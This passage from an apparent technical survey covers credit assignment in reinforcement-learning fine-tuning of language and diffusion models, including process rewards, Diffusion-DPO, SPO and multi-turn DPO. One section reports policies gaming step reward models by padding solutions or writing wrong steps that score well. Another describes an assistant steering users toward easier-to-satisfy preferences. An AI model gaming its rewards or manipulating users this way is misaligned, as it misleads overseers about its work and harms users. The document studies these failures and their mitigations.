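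Training used about 5.3 million responses, with 16 responses to each of 32 questions in each of 10,400 updates. With so many samples, the noise that makes single updates unreliable largely averages out. The result shows that step labels aren't necessary for strong reasoning, but they might still have helped, because it measures improvement over the starting model and not over a model trained with step labels.

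The DeepSeek team avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether outcome-based or process-based, because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have required more compute and complicated training. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, the team did try a process reward model early on. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

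The second difficulty grows when a model corrects itself. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero increasingly stopped, wrote "wait" and reconsidered. Suppose a model writes "12 + 5 = 18. Wait, that should be 17" and then reaches the right final answer. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, so their scheme would penalise the correction as well as the slip. A final-answer reward gives the recovery full credit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that self-correction would not emerge if rewards controlled every step. This is too strong as a general claim, because a rollout-based advantage would reward the correction for restoring the chance of success.

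### What remains when the data are matched

VinePPO is a useful test because it changes only PPO's advantage estimate. Kazemnejad and colleagues gave every method the same starting model and 64 responses per training question, and they ran VinePPO with the settings they had tuned for PPO. VinePPO scored higher than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both GSM8K and MATH, with a larger margin on the harder MATH problems. Its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long with a 7-billion-parameter one. It still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner, in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds of the time with the larger one.

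The comparison with GRPO and RLOO doesn't fully control for computation. The 64 responses don't include VinePPO's rollouts, which estimate values but don't train the policy directly. GRPO could have used the same computation to generate more responses, and the results of Wei and colleagues suggest that GRPO benefits from larger batches.

Rollouts also take a lot of compute when solutions are long. If a solution has $m$ steps and $T$ tokens, finishing it $K$ times from each step takes roughly $KmT/2$ extra tokens, because the average completion covers half the solution. With ten steps and nine rollouts per step, that is 45 times the length of the solution. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts DeepSeek-R1's average on the 2025 AIME at about 23,000 tokens. A solution of that length with 100 steps would need about 10 million tokens for nine rollouts per step. Longer steps would reduce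 the number of tokens but make the credit coarser.

*Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both rollouts and a critic. Its method, GN-IVO, samples a group of responses to one problem and cuts them off after the same randomly chosen number of steps. It then trains the policy so that the log-ratios of these beginnings match the final scores within the group. At the optimum, the log-ratio of a beginning equals the rise in value since the prompt, so the policy can learn the relative values of partial solutions from final scores alone. The table compares methods with the same group size on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by the percentage of problems solved with a single answer.

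| Test | RLOO | GRPO | GN-IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| Minerva Math | 30.1 | 29.7 | 31.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.8 | 39.2 | 39.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |

GN-IVO's gains over GRPO are consistent but small. AMC has 40 problems and the two AIME tests have 30 each, so the gain on each test is only one or two problems. With Llama-3.1-8B, GN-IVO solved three more AMC problems than GRPO but scored lower on OlympiadBench (17.3% against 18.8%).

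Some of the gain may come from the new loss instead of step credit. Choi and colleagues tested this on writing tasks with a version of GN-IVO that treats the whole response as one step. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B as a helpful assistant, the average reward was 2.01 with GRPO, 2.56 with the one-step version and 3.37 with the full method, so step credit accounted for more than half of the improvement over GRPO. On short summaries, the one-step version scored slightly higher than the full method, 3.40 against 3.35. They report no such test for mathematics, where it would be most informative.

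There is no single figure in this literature for how much step-level credit helps. Zhang reviews 69 papers on credit assignment published up to July 2026 and declines to rank their results because their baselines, budgets and tasks differ too much. Zhang describes uniform credit as crude but workable for shorter trajectories, and expects it to become less informative in long agent runs, where process labels for tool use raise separate questions.

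### Gaming the step rewards

A policy can learn to write steps that the PRM scores highly even though they are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists this as one reason to avoid PRMs, and the DeepSeek team gave a similar reason. The team had a related problem with a reward model for general helpfulness. In a later training stage, the team used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead the policy to exploit them.

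*Math-Shepherd* reports a milder case of the same weakness. Before PPO, choosing solutions with its reward model solved 37.3% of MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After the policy had trained on step rewards, the reward model scored 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. The policy still improved, so this doesn't prove that it gamed the reward model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

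The policy can game a PRM even when the PRM's scores are correct. If PPO sums those scores, the policy can raise the total by padding its solutions with extra steps, as with the summed Q-values discussed earlier.

Rewarding the change in the score removes the incentive to pad. If the last step's reward is the result of the final-answer check minus the previous score, the method is potential-based shaping, so a bad PRM can't change which policy is best. But solutions A and C also get the same total reward, so these step rewards can't train the policy to favor sound reasoning.

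A can score higher than C only if the step judgements affect the total, but then the PRM's mistakes affect it too. A developer can limit the effect of those mistakes by giving a reward of 1 if the answer is right and the PRM accepts every step, and 0 otherwise. Padding a solution with extra steps then doesn't raise its reward, and a wrong answer gets 0 however convincing its derivation is. The policy can still be rewarded for a solution with errors that the PRM misses, but only if the final answer is right.

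A model can also game final-answer rewards, as solution C shows, and it has more opportunities to do so outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction, which might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If raters judge each action on its merits and the training objective ignores later ratings, changing what users will want later doesn't increase the assistant's reward. The case for step labels is therefore weakest where a program can check the answer and nobody needs the reasoning, as in a mathematics contest. It is stronger in teaching, where a student needs a correct explanation, and in tasks where conduct that nobody would approve of can produce a good result.

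## What does a preference between two finished images say about the denoising steps?

A preference between two finished images shows which one a rater liked, but not which denoising steps made it better. In theory, a developer can treat the whole path from noise to image as one action without changing which model is best. Practical methods apply the final preference to every step separately, which is a stronger assumption. Models trained this way usually improve, but models trained with judgments of individual steps have learned faster and scored somewhat higher, as long as the method judged half-finished images well enough.

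### From images to paths

Researchers write $c$ for the prompt, $x_T$ for the random noise at the start and $x_0$ for the finished image, so the step number counts down. A standard sampler draws each image from a normal distribution around the network's prediction:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\; \sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

The sampler fixes the spread $\sigma_t$, so the probability of one step (strictly, its probability density) has a simple formula. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of a path. The probability of the finished image is much harder to find, because many paths lead to the same image and all of them count:

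$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; dx_{1:T}.$$

An ordinary language model avoids this integral because the finished text records every token choice, so only one path leads to it. Developers can't apply DPO directly to images because it needs the log-ratio of the finished output. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that computing an image's probability means solving a differential equation, which takes too much computation for training.

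The usual solution is to treat the path as the action instead of the image. Suppose the reward $r(x_0, c)$ depends only on the finished image, and the KL penalty compares whole paths. The best policy then has the same form as in DPO:

$$\pi^*(x_{0:T} \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, e^{r(x_0, c)/\beta}.$$

All paths to the same image share the factor $e^{r(x_0,c)/\beta}$. Summing their probabilities under the optimal path policy therefore gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\, e^{r(x_0,c)/\beta}/Z(c)$, the same distribution over images that is optimal when the image itself is the action.

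The starting noise complicates this slightly. The formula makes promising starting noises more likely, whereas a real sampler draws them all from a fixed distribution. With that restriction, the log-ratios of the best policy's steps satisfy

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)} = V^*(x_{t-1}) - V^*(x_t),$$

and their sum along a path is $r(x_0, c) - V^*(x_T)$. Two images usually start from different noise, so $V^*(x_T)$ cancels in a comparison only if all starting noises are about equally promising. This corresponds to the condition that two text answers have the same prompt.

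The identity also shows that a step deserves credit if it raises the value of the unfinished image. The path to a preferred image can therefore include steps that lowered that value.

### How Diffusion-DPO spreads the label

Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023. Its derivation starts by applying the Bradley-Terry model to paths. Let $\Delta_t$ be the log-ratio of the preferred image's path at step $t$ minus that of the rejected image's path:

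$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^w \mid x_t^w, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^w \mid x_t^w, c)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^l \mid x_t^l, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^l \mid x_t^l, c)}.$$

The data contain only finished images, so the loss averages over the paths by which the model could have reached them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t \right] \right).$$

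At this point the label still applies to the whole path, and no individual step has to favour the preferred image. But the loss is impractical because sampling only the paths that end at a given image is intractable, and the paths depend on the model being trained. Lai, Song and colleagues add that each path has 100 to 1,000 steps, and that training would need the probability of every step under both the model and the reference model.

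The next stage replaces the loss with an upper bound. The function $-\log \sigma$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Using this once moves the average over paths outside the logarithm, which makes every path that could have led to the preferred image count as a winning path. Using it again separates the steps:

$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t \right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \sigma\big( \beta\, T\, \Delta_t \big).$$

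Each update can now use one randomly chosen step, because the right-hand side is an average over steps. But each step is now trained on the final label separately, with a factor of $T$, as if that step alone explained the whole preference.

For a path of two steps with $\beta = 1$, both sides of the inequality equal 0.13 if $\Delta_1 = \Delta_2 = 1$. If $\Delta_1 = 3$ and $\Delta_2 = -1$, the sum and the left side are unchanged, but the right side rises to 1.06. Nearly all of that comes from the second step, so training pushes that step strongly towards the preferred image, even though the path as a whole already favours it. The bound is exact only when all steps contribute equally, and correct credit is rarely equal across steps.

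The third stage deals with the missing paths. Instead of reconstructing how the model might have reached an image, Diffusion-DPO adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the finished image:

$$x_t = a_t\, x_0 + b_t\, \epsilon.$$

$a_t$ and $b_t$ set the noise level. This replacement is reasonable at first because pre-training teaches the model to reverse this noising process, but it becomes less accurate as preference training changes the model. With this replacement, a noisy copy of the preferred image also counts as preferred, even at $a_t = 0.1$ and $b_t = 0.995$, where the two noisy copies look almost the same.

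For normal distributions, the log-ratios reduce to errors in predicting the noise. Let $e_\theta$ be the model's squared error, $e_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's, and $\lambda_t$ a positive weight that depends on the noise level. The loss for one randomly chosen step is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big( -\beta\, T \lambda_t \big[ (e_\theta^w - e_{\text{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\text{ref}}^l) \big] \Big).$$

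At any chosen noise level, the loss falls if the model gets better at removing noise from the preferred image or worse at removing it from the rejected one.

*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where applying the preference between finished images to every denoising step goes wrong. For the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog", the preferred image has the better layout, but the cat's leg merges with the dog's body, and the rejected image has better details. Diffusion-DPO trains the model to imitate the preferred image at every noise level, including those where the leg takes shape.

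D3PO, another early adaptation of DPO, has a similar objective but takes the noisy images from the model's own sampling instead of adding noise artificially, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024). D3PO therefore trains on steps the model actually took, but it still applies the preference between the final images to every step.

Diffusion-DPO can make a model worse at predicting preferred images, just as DPO can lower the probability of preferred answers, because its loss depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected images. Fu, Wang and colleagues (*Diffusion-SDPO*, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO and found that the prediction errors tended to rise for both images. The error rose faster for the rejected image, so the loss fell even as the model's pictures got worse.

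Their remedy multiplies the rejected image's gradient $g^l$ by a factor $\lambda$. If $g^w$ is the preferred image's gradient and $g^w \cdot g^l$ is positive, a small update doesn't raise the preferred image's error as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w \cdot g^l}.$$

With $g^w = (1, 0)$ and $g^l = (2, 1)$, the limit on $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the ordinary update with $\lambda = 1$ would make the model worse at the preferred image. The remedy protects that image but doesn't change which steps get the label.

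### Treating denoising as a sequence of actions

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each finished image instead of a comparison. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of using such scores. One of them, reward-weighted regression, treats the finished image as one action. It generates images and trains the model on them with the usual denoising loss, giving more weight to images with higher rewards. However, this loss is only a bound on the image's log-probability, so the method maximises the expected reward only very approximately.

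Their own method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), treats each denoising step as an action. Because the action is the next image itself, the sampler's random noise is part of the policy, and the transitions are deterministic. The reward comes only at the end, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x_0, c)] = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right].$$

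This is REINFORCE with steps in place of tokens. It is also unbiased for the image as a single action, since averaging over the paths to an image gives the gradient that nobody can compute directly:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c) \,\big|\, x_0 \big] = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c).$$

Black and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using rewards for small file size, large file size and high predicted aesthetic rating. With the same number of scored images, DDPO reached clearly higher rewards on all three tasks.

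DDPO multiplies every step's gradient by the same final reward, as *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) also points out, so better credit assignment can't explain this result. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) shows that, when the samples come from the current model, DDPO's update raises or lowers each step's log-probability in proportion to the finished image's advantage. DDPO's main benefit over reward-weighted regression is that it uses exact step probabilities. A developer working with images may therefore need to treat denoising as a sequence of steps just to calculate the gradient, even if every step gets the same credit.

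A final reward also gives no guidance when every image fails. Black and colleagues found that the original model never succeeded at some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". They thought training on such a prompt alone would probably never improve the results, and they attributed the improvement they saw to what the model learned from other prompts.

Newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, use flow matching, in which the starting noise normally determines the whole image. The steps are then not random, so there are no step probabilities to train. *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Flow-GRPO (2025) solves this by replacing the deterministic sampler with an equivalent random one. Flow-GRPO then applies GRPO, giving the same advantage to every step of an image.

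### Which steps fix the layout and which the detail

Noise levels usually run from 1,000 (pure noise) to 0 (a finished image). At high noise levels, the model settles the layout, such as where a cat and a dog are and how they are posed. At lower levels, it fills in edges, textures and small parts. Different steps can therefore affect a rater's preference in different ways. If a rater chose an image for its layout, the label contains little information about the late steps and may be wrong for them.

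Liang and colleagues' method, step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO), compares images during denoising. They tested it with different ranges of noise levels, and the table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. PickScore and HPS v2 come from models that predict which images people prefer, and the aesthetic score measures visual appeal without regard to the prompt.

| Noise levels trained | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetic score |
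|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.53 | 23.79 | 5.37 |
| 0–250 | 20.61 | 23.34 | 5.41 |
| 250–500 | 20.60 | 25.60 | 5.34 |
| 500–750 | 20.43 | 24.91 | 5.58 |
| 0–750 | 21.43 | 26.45 | 5.89 |
| 0–1,000 | 19.77 | 22.72 | 5.11 |

Adding the noisiest quarter of the steps made the model worse than before training. Liang and colleagues say this is because these steps create hardly any detail and their images are very noisy. Training on any of the three narrower ranges alone improved the model little, although a narrower range also means fewer comparisons per image.

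Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation*, also found that the middle of the path matters most. They used the CLIP score to measure how well images matched their prompts. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 3.20. Training on all noise levels raised the score to 3.31, and training only on levels 200 to 700 raised it to 3.32. Training on half the steps was therefore enough for the whole gain, but training on only a tenth of them brought no clear improvement.

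### How much does uniform credit cost?

Shi and colleagues' method, denoised distribution estimation (DDE), applies the preference label to the finished image that the model predicts in a single step from a noisy one. It uses the noising process to estimate the steps leading up to that noisy image. The resulting loss gives more weight to the middle denoising steps without a separate judge.

The table compares DDE with three simpler methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the percentage of test images that scored higher than the original model's. Fine-tuning trains only on the preferred images, uniform credit weights all steps equally, as Diffusion-DPO and D3PO do, and discounting gives more weight to the early, noisy steps.

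| Method | CLIP | HPS | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred images | 58.0 | 73.6 | 68.4 |
| Uniform credit | 60.4 | 68.4 | 66.6 |
| Discounting | 57.7 | 73.0 | 59.5 |
| DDE | 65.6 | 76.7 | 72.7 |

DDE did best, but uniform credit still beat the original model on most images. Uniform credit did no better overall than simple fine-tuning, which suggests that the model learned little from the rejected images when credit was uniform.

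Discounting improved one of the three measures and worsened the other two. On the larger model, SDXL, it scored below uniform credit on all three, and below the original model on HPS and PickScore. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 20 steps, the last step gets only 14% of the first step's weight. That weighting suits a preference about layout but not one about detail, and no fixed schedule can suit both.

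The results from Shi and colleagues show that uniform credit can be improved on, but not that it is harmful. In an ablation called DDE-Step, they applied the final label directly to the noisy image and got a CLIP score of 3.17, below the original model's 3.20. They conclude that using final labels at intermediate steps doesn't help and may do harm. But their uniform baseline also uses final labels at intermediate steps, and it scored 3.31, so something else in DDE-Step must have contributed to its low score.

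### Comparing images that share a noisy beginning

SPO uses a separate preference for each denoising step. The model generates four candidates for the next image from the current noisy one. A judge picks the best and the worst, DPO trains on that pair, and a randomly chosen candidate becomes the starting point for the next step. Step-DPO applies the same idea to mathematics, and both methods are valid when the judge picks the candidate more likely to lead to a good final result.

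The table compares SPO with methods that use only final labels or rewards, again on Stable Diffusion 1.5. ImageReward is another model that predicts human preferences.

| Method | Signal for each step | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 20.53 | 23.79 | −0.16 | 5.37 |
| DDPO | Final reward | 21.06 | 24.91 | 0.08 | 5.59 |
| D3PO | Final preference | 20.76 | 23.97 | −0.12 | 5.53 |
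| Diffusion-DPO | Final preference | 20.98 | 25.05 | 0.11 | 5.51 |
| SPO | Preference at that step | 21.43 | 26.45 | 0.17 | 5.89 |

SPO also used less compute than Diffusion-DPO. It took 80 GPU-hours, including the training of its judge, compared with 384 for Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, SPO took 234 GPU-hours and Diffusion-DPO took 4,800.

These methods differ in more than credit assignment. SPO trains on fresh images from the current model, whereas Diffusion-DPO trains on a fixed dataset. DDPO and D3PO also train on fresh images, and their reward model was PickScore, which Liang and colleagues also used as the basis for SPO's judge. These two are therefore the fairer comparison, and SPO beat both on every measure.

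Labels on finished images have an advantage in layout. On GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the right objects, colours and positions, SDXL scored 53.4% before training, 55.2% with SPO and 59.6% with Diffusion-DPO. Two candidates that are one step apart have almost the same layout, so SPO's judge rarely compares different layouts. A comparison of finished images includes those differences.

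The best unit may again lie between one step and the whole path. On SDXL, candidates were too similar after one step to compare reliably, so Liang and colleagues ran each candidate for several steps before the judge compared them. PickScore was 22.85 with one step, 23.06 with four and 22.95 with six.

Zhang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of step credit when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO. Their diffusion-based reward model (DRM) can score both finished and noisy images, so they used it for both methods they compared. Ordinary GRPO used only the finished image's score. Step-GRPO generated six candidates from the same noisy image at each step and compared their scores. Subtracting the group's average removes most of the value that comes from the shared starting image, so each candidate gets something close to an advantage.

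| Training | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
| GRPO with DRM, final score only | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 |
| Step-GRPO with DRM | 1.17 | 17.04 | 10.28 |

Training on the final score alone achieved between 68% and 84% of Step-GRPO's improvement, depending on the measure. The difference in speed was larger, with Step-GRPO converging about 3.5 times faster in GPU time. We would expect this if giving every step the same credit produces a gradient that is right on average but noisy.

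### Can a judge of noisy images be trusted?

Methods like SPO and Step-GRPO move the credit-assignment problem from the image generator to the judge. People label finished images, so the judge's training data have no labels for noisy ones. SPO's judge, DRM and the judge in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) all learn from labelled pairs in which both images have equal noise added and the original label is kept. This resembles what Diffusion-DPO does and is open to the same objection.

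The last of these papers introduces latent preference optimisation (LPO) and measures how often the objection might apply. In Pick-a-Pic, a public set of image preferences, nearly half of the preferred images had a lower aesthetic score than the rejected image, and about 40% had a lower CLIP score. More than 70% were worse on at least one of the two. If an image was preferred for its details, enough noise will hide them, and the other image may then look better. LPO therefore uses only about 169,000 of the 512,000 pairs, in which the preferred image was no worse on two measures of fit to the prompt and at most slightly worse in aesthetic score.

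A wrong label does limited damage to a judge because the judge learns from many pairs with a logistic loss. The prediction that minimizes this loss is the probability that a rater would prefer the first finished image, given only the two noisy ones. If the noise has hidden the decisive details, this probability is near 50%, and a well-trained judge's prediction is too. The noisy images therefore don't have to rank in the same order as the finished ones. The judge effectively learns a rough value function, much as an outcome reward model does when it predicts the final answer from partial solutions.

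DRM's accuracy at predicting human preferences fits this account. On a test set, it was 74.0% without noise, 73.0% at noise level 500 and 65.1% at level 750. Some of the decline is unavoidable, because a very noisy image leaves much of the finished picture undecided.

These figures probably overstate how well the judge does during training. They come from pairs of different images, whereas Step-GRPO compares candidates that were identical one step earlier. Those candidates differ much less in true value, so the judge should make more mistakes. The noisy images in the test also come from adding noise to finished ones, and they may not resemble those the policy produces after training has changed it.

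A poor judge can eliminate the benefit of assigning credit to individual steps. When Liang and colleagues used PickScore, which was trained only on finished images, to judge SPO's noisy candidates, the resulting model scored 20.28 on PickScore. The original model scored 20.53, and the model trained with SPO's own judge scored 21.43. Using SPO's judge without information about the noise level gave 21.19.

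Training on the noisiest steps may therefore have hurt SPO because its judge couldn't assess them, not because they don't matter. SPO's judge first converts a noisy image into a predicted clean one, which is very blurred at high noise levels. LPO builds its judge from a diffusion model, which has learned to extract information from noisy images. LPO trains with this judge on noise levels up to 950, and the LPO paper reports that the high levels are crucial to the result. LPO also discards pairs whose scores are too close, while SPO labels the best and worst of four candidates even when they are nearly tied.

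A developer could avoid judging noisy images by finishing them and scoring the results, as VinePPO does with partial solutions. If an image takes 50 steps, finishing it once from every step takes about 1,250 extra steps, 25 times as many as generating the image itself. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to TempFlow-GRPO (2025), which divides the final score more precisely among the steps but needs much more sampling during training.

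### When diffusion models write text

Some language models also use diffusion. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in some of them at each step, in any order. Its steps are discrete, but many paths can still lead to the same text. For an answer $y$ of $n$ words, filled in one at a time in random order, the probability is an average over all $n!$ orders:

$$p_\theta(y \mid c) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders } o}\; \prod_{k=1}^{n} p_\theta\big(y_{o_k} \mid y_{o_1}, \dots, y_{o_{k-1}}, c\big).$$

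Even ten words have 3,628,800 possible orders. If the model were perfectly consistent, every order would give the same product, but training doesn't guarantee this. As with images, developers therefore can't compute the exact DPO loss and have to estimate or bound the log-probability.

The formula for the best policy over paths suggests a way to divide the problem into steps without labelling the unfinished text. Let $x_t$ be a partly filled answer. Conditioning the best policy on $x_t$ gives

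$$\pi^*(y \mid x_t, c) = \frac{1}{Z(x_t, c)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_t, c)\, e^{r(y, c)/\beta}.$$

Each partly filled answer thus defines its own one-action problem, in which $x_t$ is part of the prompt and the action is to complete the text. The label still applies to the finished answer, which is what the rater judged. DDE similarly applies the label to the finished image that the model predicts.

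The two answers about the blue sky both begin with "Air scatters blue light more than red", and their second sentences each have ten words. If the second sentence is blank in both, the two partial texts are identical, so $Z(x_t, c)$ cancels and the preference is a valid comparison of the two completions. A model that predicts all ten words at once can also approximate each completion's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, although this ignores how the words depend on one another.

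If random words are blank in each answer instead, one partial text may already contain "sea" while the other contains "Scattered". The partition functions then differ, because completions of the first text are likely to score lower than completions of the second. A DPO loss that leaves out the partition functions attributes to the completion an advantage that was already in the visible words.

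## What changes when the environment responds unpredictably?

An agent can choose well and still get a bad result, because part of its trajectory comes from tools, websites and users. When their responses are random, policy gradients are still correct on average, although each update is noisier. DPO on whole trajectories lacks this guarantee because it attributes the entire difference between two results to the agent's choices. It can therefore learn to prefer the worse of two actions, no matter how many comparisons it trains on.

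### The multi-turn DPO loss and its leftover term

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives a version of DPO for models that solve mathematics problems by writing code, running it and reading the output. In turn $t$, the agent outputs $a_t$ and the environment replies with $o_t$. The state $s_t$ contains the prompt and all earlier outputs and replies. A run $\tau$ of $T$ turns gets one score, $r(\tau)$, and the KL penalty applies only to the agent's outputs.

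As with tokens, the best policy follows from working backwards from the end:

$$Q^*(s_T, a_T) = r(\tau), \qquad Q^*(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big] \;\text{ for } t < T,$$

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, e^{Q^*(s_t, a)/\beta}, \qquad \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t).$$

(This $Q^*$ leaves out the reference-policy term that the token derivation included.) The new element is the expectation over $o_t$. A token leads to exactly one next state, but an agent has to choose its output before it sees the reply, so the output's worth is an average over possible replies. Adding up the last equation over all the turns gives

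$$r(\tau) = \underbrace{\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{policy term}} + \underbrace{V^*(s_1)}_{\text{cancels between runs}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \Big( V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big] \Big)}_{\text{leftover term } C(\tau)}.$$

The first two terms, DPO's implicit reward and a starting value that cancels between runs with the same prompt, also appear in the token derivation. The remaining term measures how much better or worse the environment's replies were than the agent could have expected. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives a decomposition of the same form for ordinary reinforcement learning. It treats the environment as an imaginary second agent, "nature", and defines skill as the contribution of the real agent's actions and luck as the contribution of nature's.

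Dropping the leftover term gives the multi-turn DPO (M-DPO) loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \sum_{t \in \tau^w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta \sum_{t \in \tau^l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \right).$$

Xiong and colleagues state that this loss is valid only if the leftover term is zero, as it is when transitions are deterministic. Their own application mostly meets this condition because the code the model writes determines the output. They say the loss is biased in settings such as conversations, where a person or another language model writes the replies. Xie and colleagues likewise limit their DPO-based method to deterministic transitions, because otherwise the link between log-ratios and score fails for individual trajectories.

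Random replies matter only if they change the agent's prospects. A new timestamp on a search page is harmless, and so is a brief server error that one retry fixes, but a flight that sells out may ruin the run. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 90%, the size of the leftover term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of $V^*(s_{t+1})$. Small random changes can therefore add up over a long run. If each of 25 replies typically moves the value by 0.2 points, the limit is 4 points.

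Xiong and colleagues used M-DPO to raise the accuracy of a fine-tuned Gemma-2 model with 9 billion parameters by 2.2 points on GSM8K, to 86.3%, and by 3.5 points on MATH, to 54.5%. The environment's replies came from running code, which is almost deterministic, so these results don't show how the loss behaves when replies are random.

### Why masking doesn't remove the luck

Developers usually mask the environment's tokens, leaving them out of the loss, so that the model isn't rewarded for text it didn't write. Without masking, a successful booking would train the agent to write "Booking confirmed" itself. Xiong and colleagues point out that some earlier work treated a whole completion, including external messages, as one action.

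Masking also seems to follow from the mathematics. The log-ratio of a complete run is

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(\tau \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_t \log \frac{P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)}.$$

The environment behaves the same way under both policies, so the second sum is zero, and putting the first into the DPO loss gives exactly M-DPO. This removes only the probabilities of the replies. The replies still affect the score, and therefore which run the rater prefers, and masking does not change that preference label.

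Luck then affects what the model learns about every turn. Suppose a website reports that a flight has sold out, and the agent sensibly offers the next one. Runs that reach this page tend to lose their comparisons, so M-DPO lowers the probability of that offer. The lost probability may go to responses that no run has tried.

### A safe action and a risky action

The bias is easy to calculate for a single decision. Suppose a safe action always scores 0, while a risky action scores +6 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise, for an average of +0.4. Let $\beta = 1$, and let the reference policy choose each action half the time.

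The correct policy under the KL penalty weights each action by the exponential of its *average* score. It takes the risk with probability

$$\frac{e^{0.4}}{e^{0} + e^{0.4}} = \sigma(0.4) = 60\%.$$

Now suppose DPO trains on pairs of runs, one safe and one risky, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The risky run wins a comparison with probability

$$0.2\,\sigma(6) + 0.8\,\sigma(-1) = 0.200 + 0.215 = 41\%.$$

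With a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$, DPO's predicted probability that the risky run wins equals the policy's probability of taking the risk. The loss is therefore lowest when the policy takes the risk 41% of the time, and more data only make that estimate more precise.

The leftover term is +5.6 after a lucky risky run (6 − 0.4) and −1.4 after an unlucky one. These average to zero over many runs, so a least-squares fit to the scores would find the correct mean. A comparison passes the leftover term through the logistic function, which flattens out at large values. A run that wins by 6 points is only slightly more likely to be preferred than one that wins by 3, so the rare large gain can't make up for the frequent small losses.

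A third method gives each whole run a weight of $e^{r(\tau)}$ and trains on the weighted runs. This is the right solution for text, where the model controls the entire trajectory. Here the weight of the risky action is

$$0.2\,e^{6} + 0.8\,e^{-1} = 81,$$

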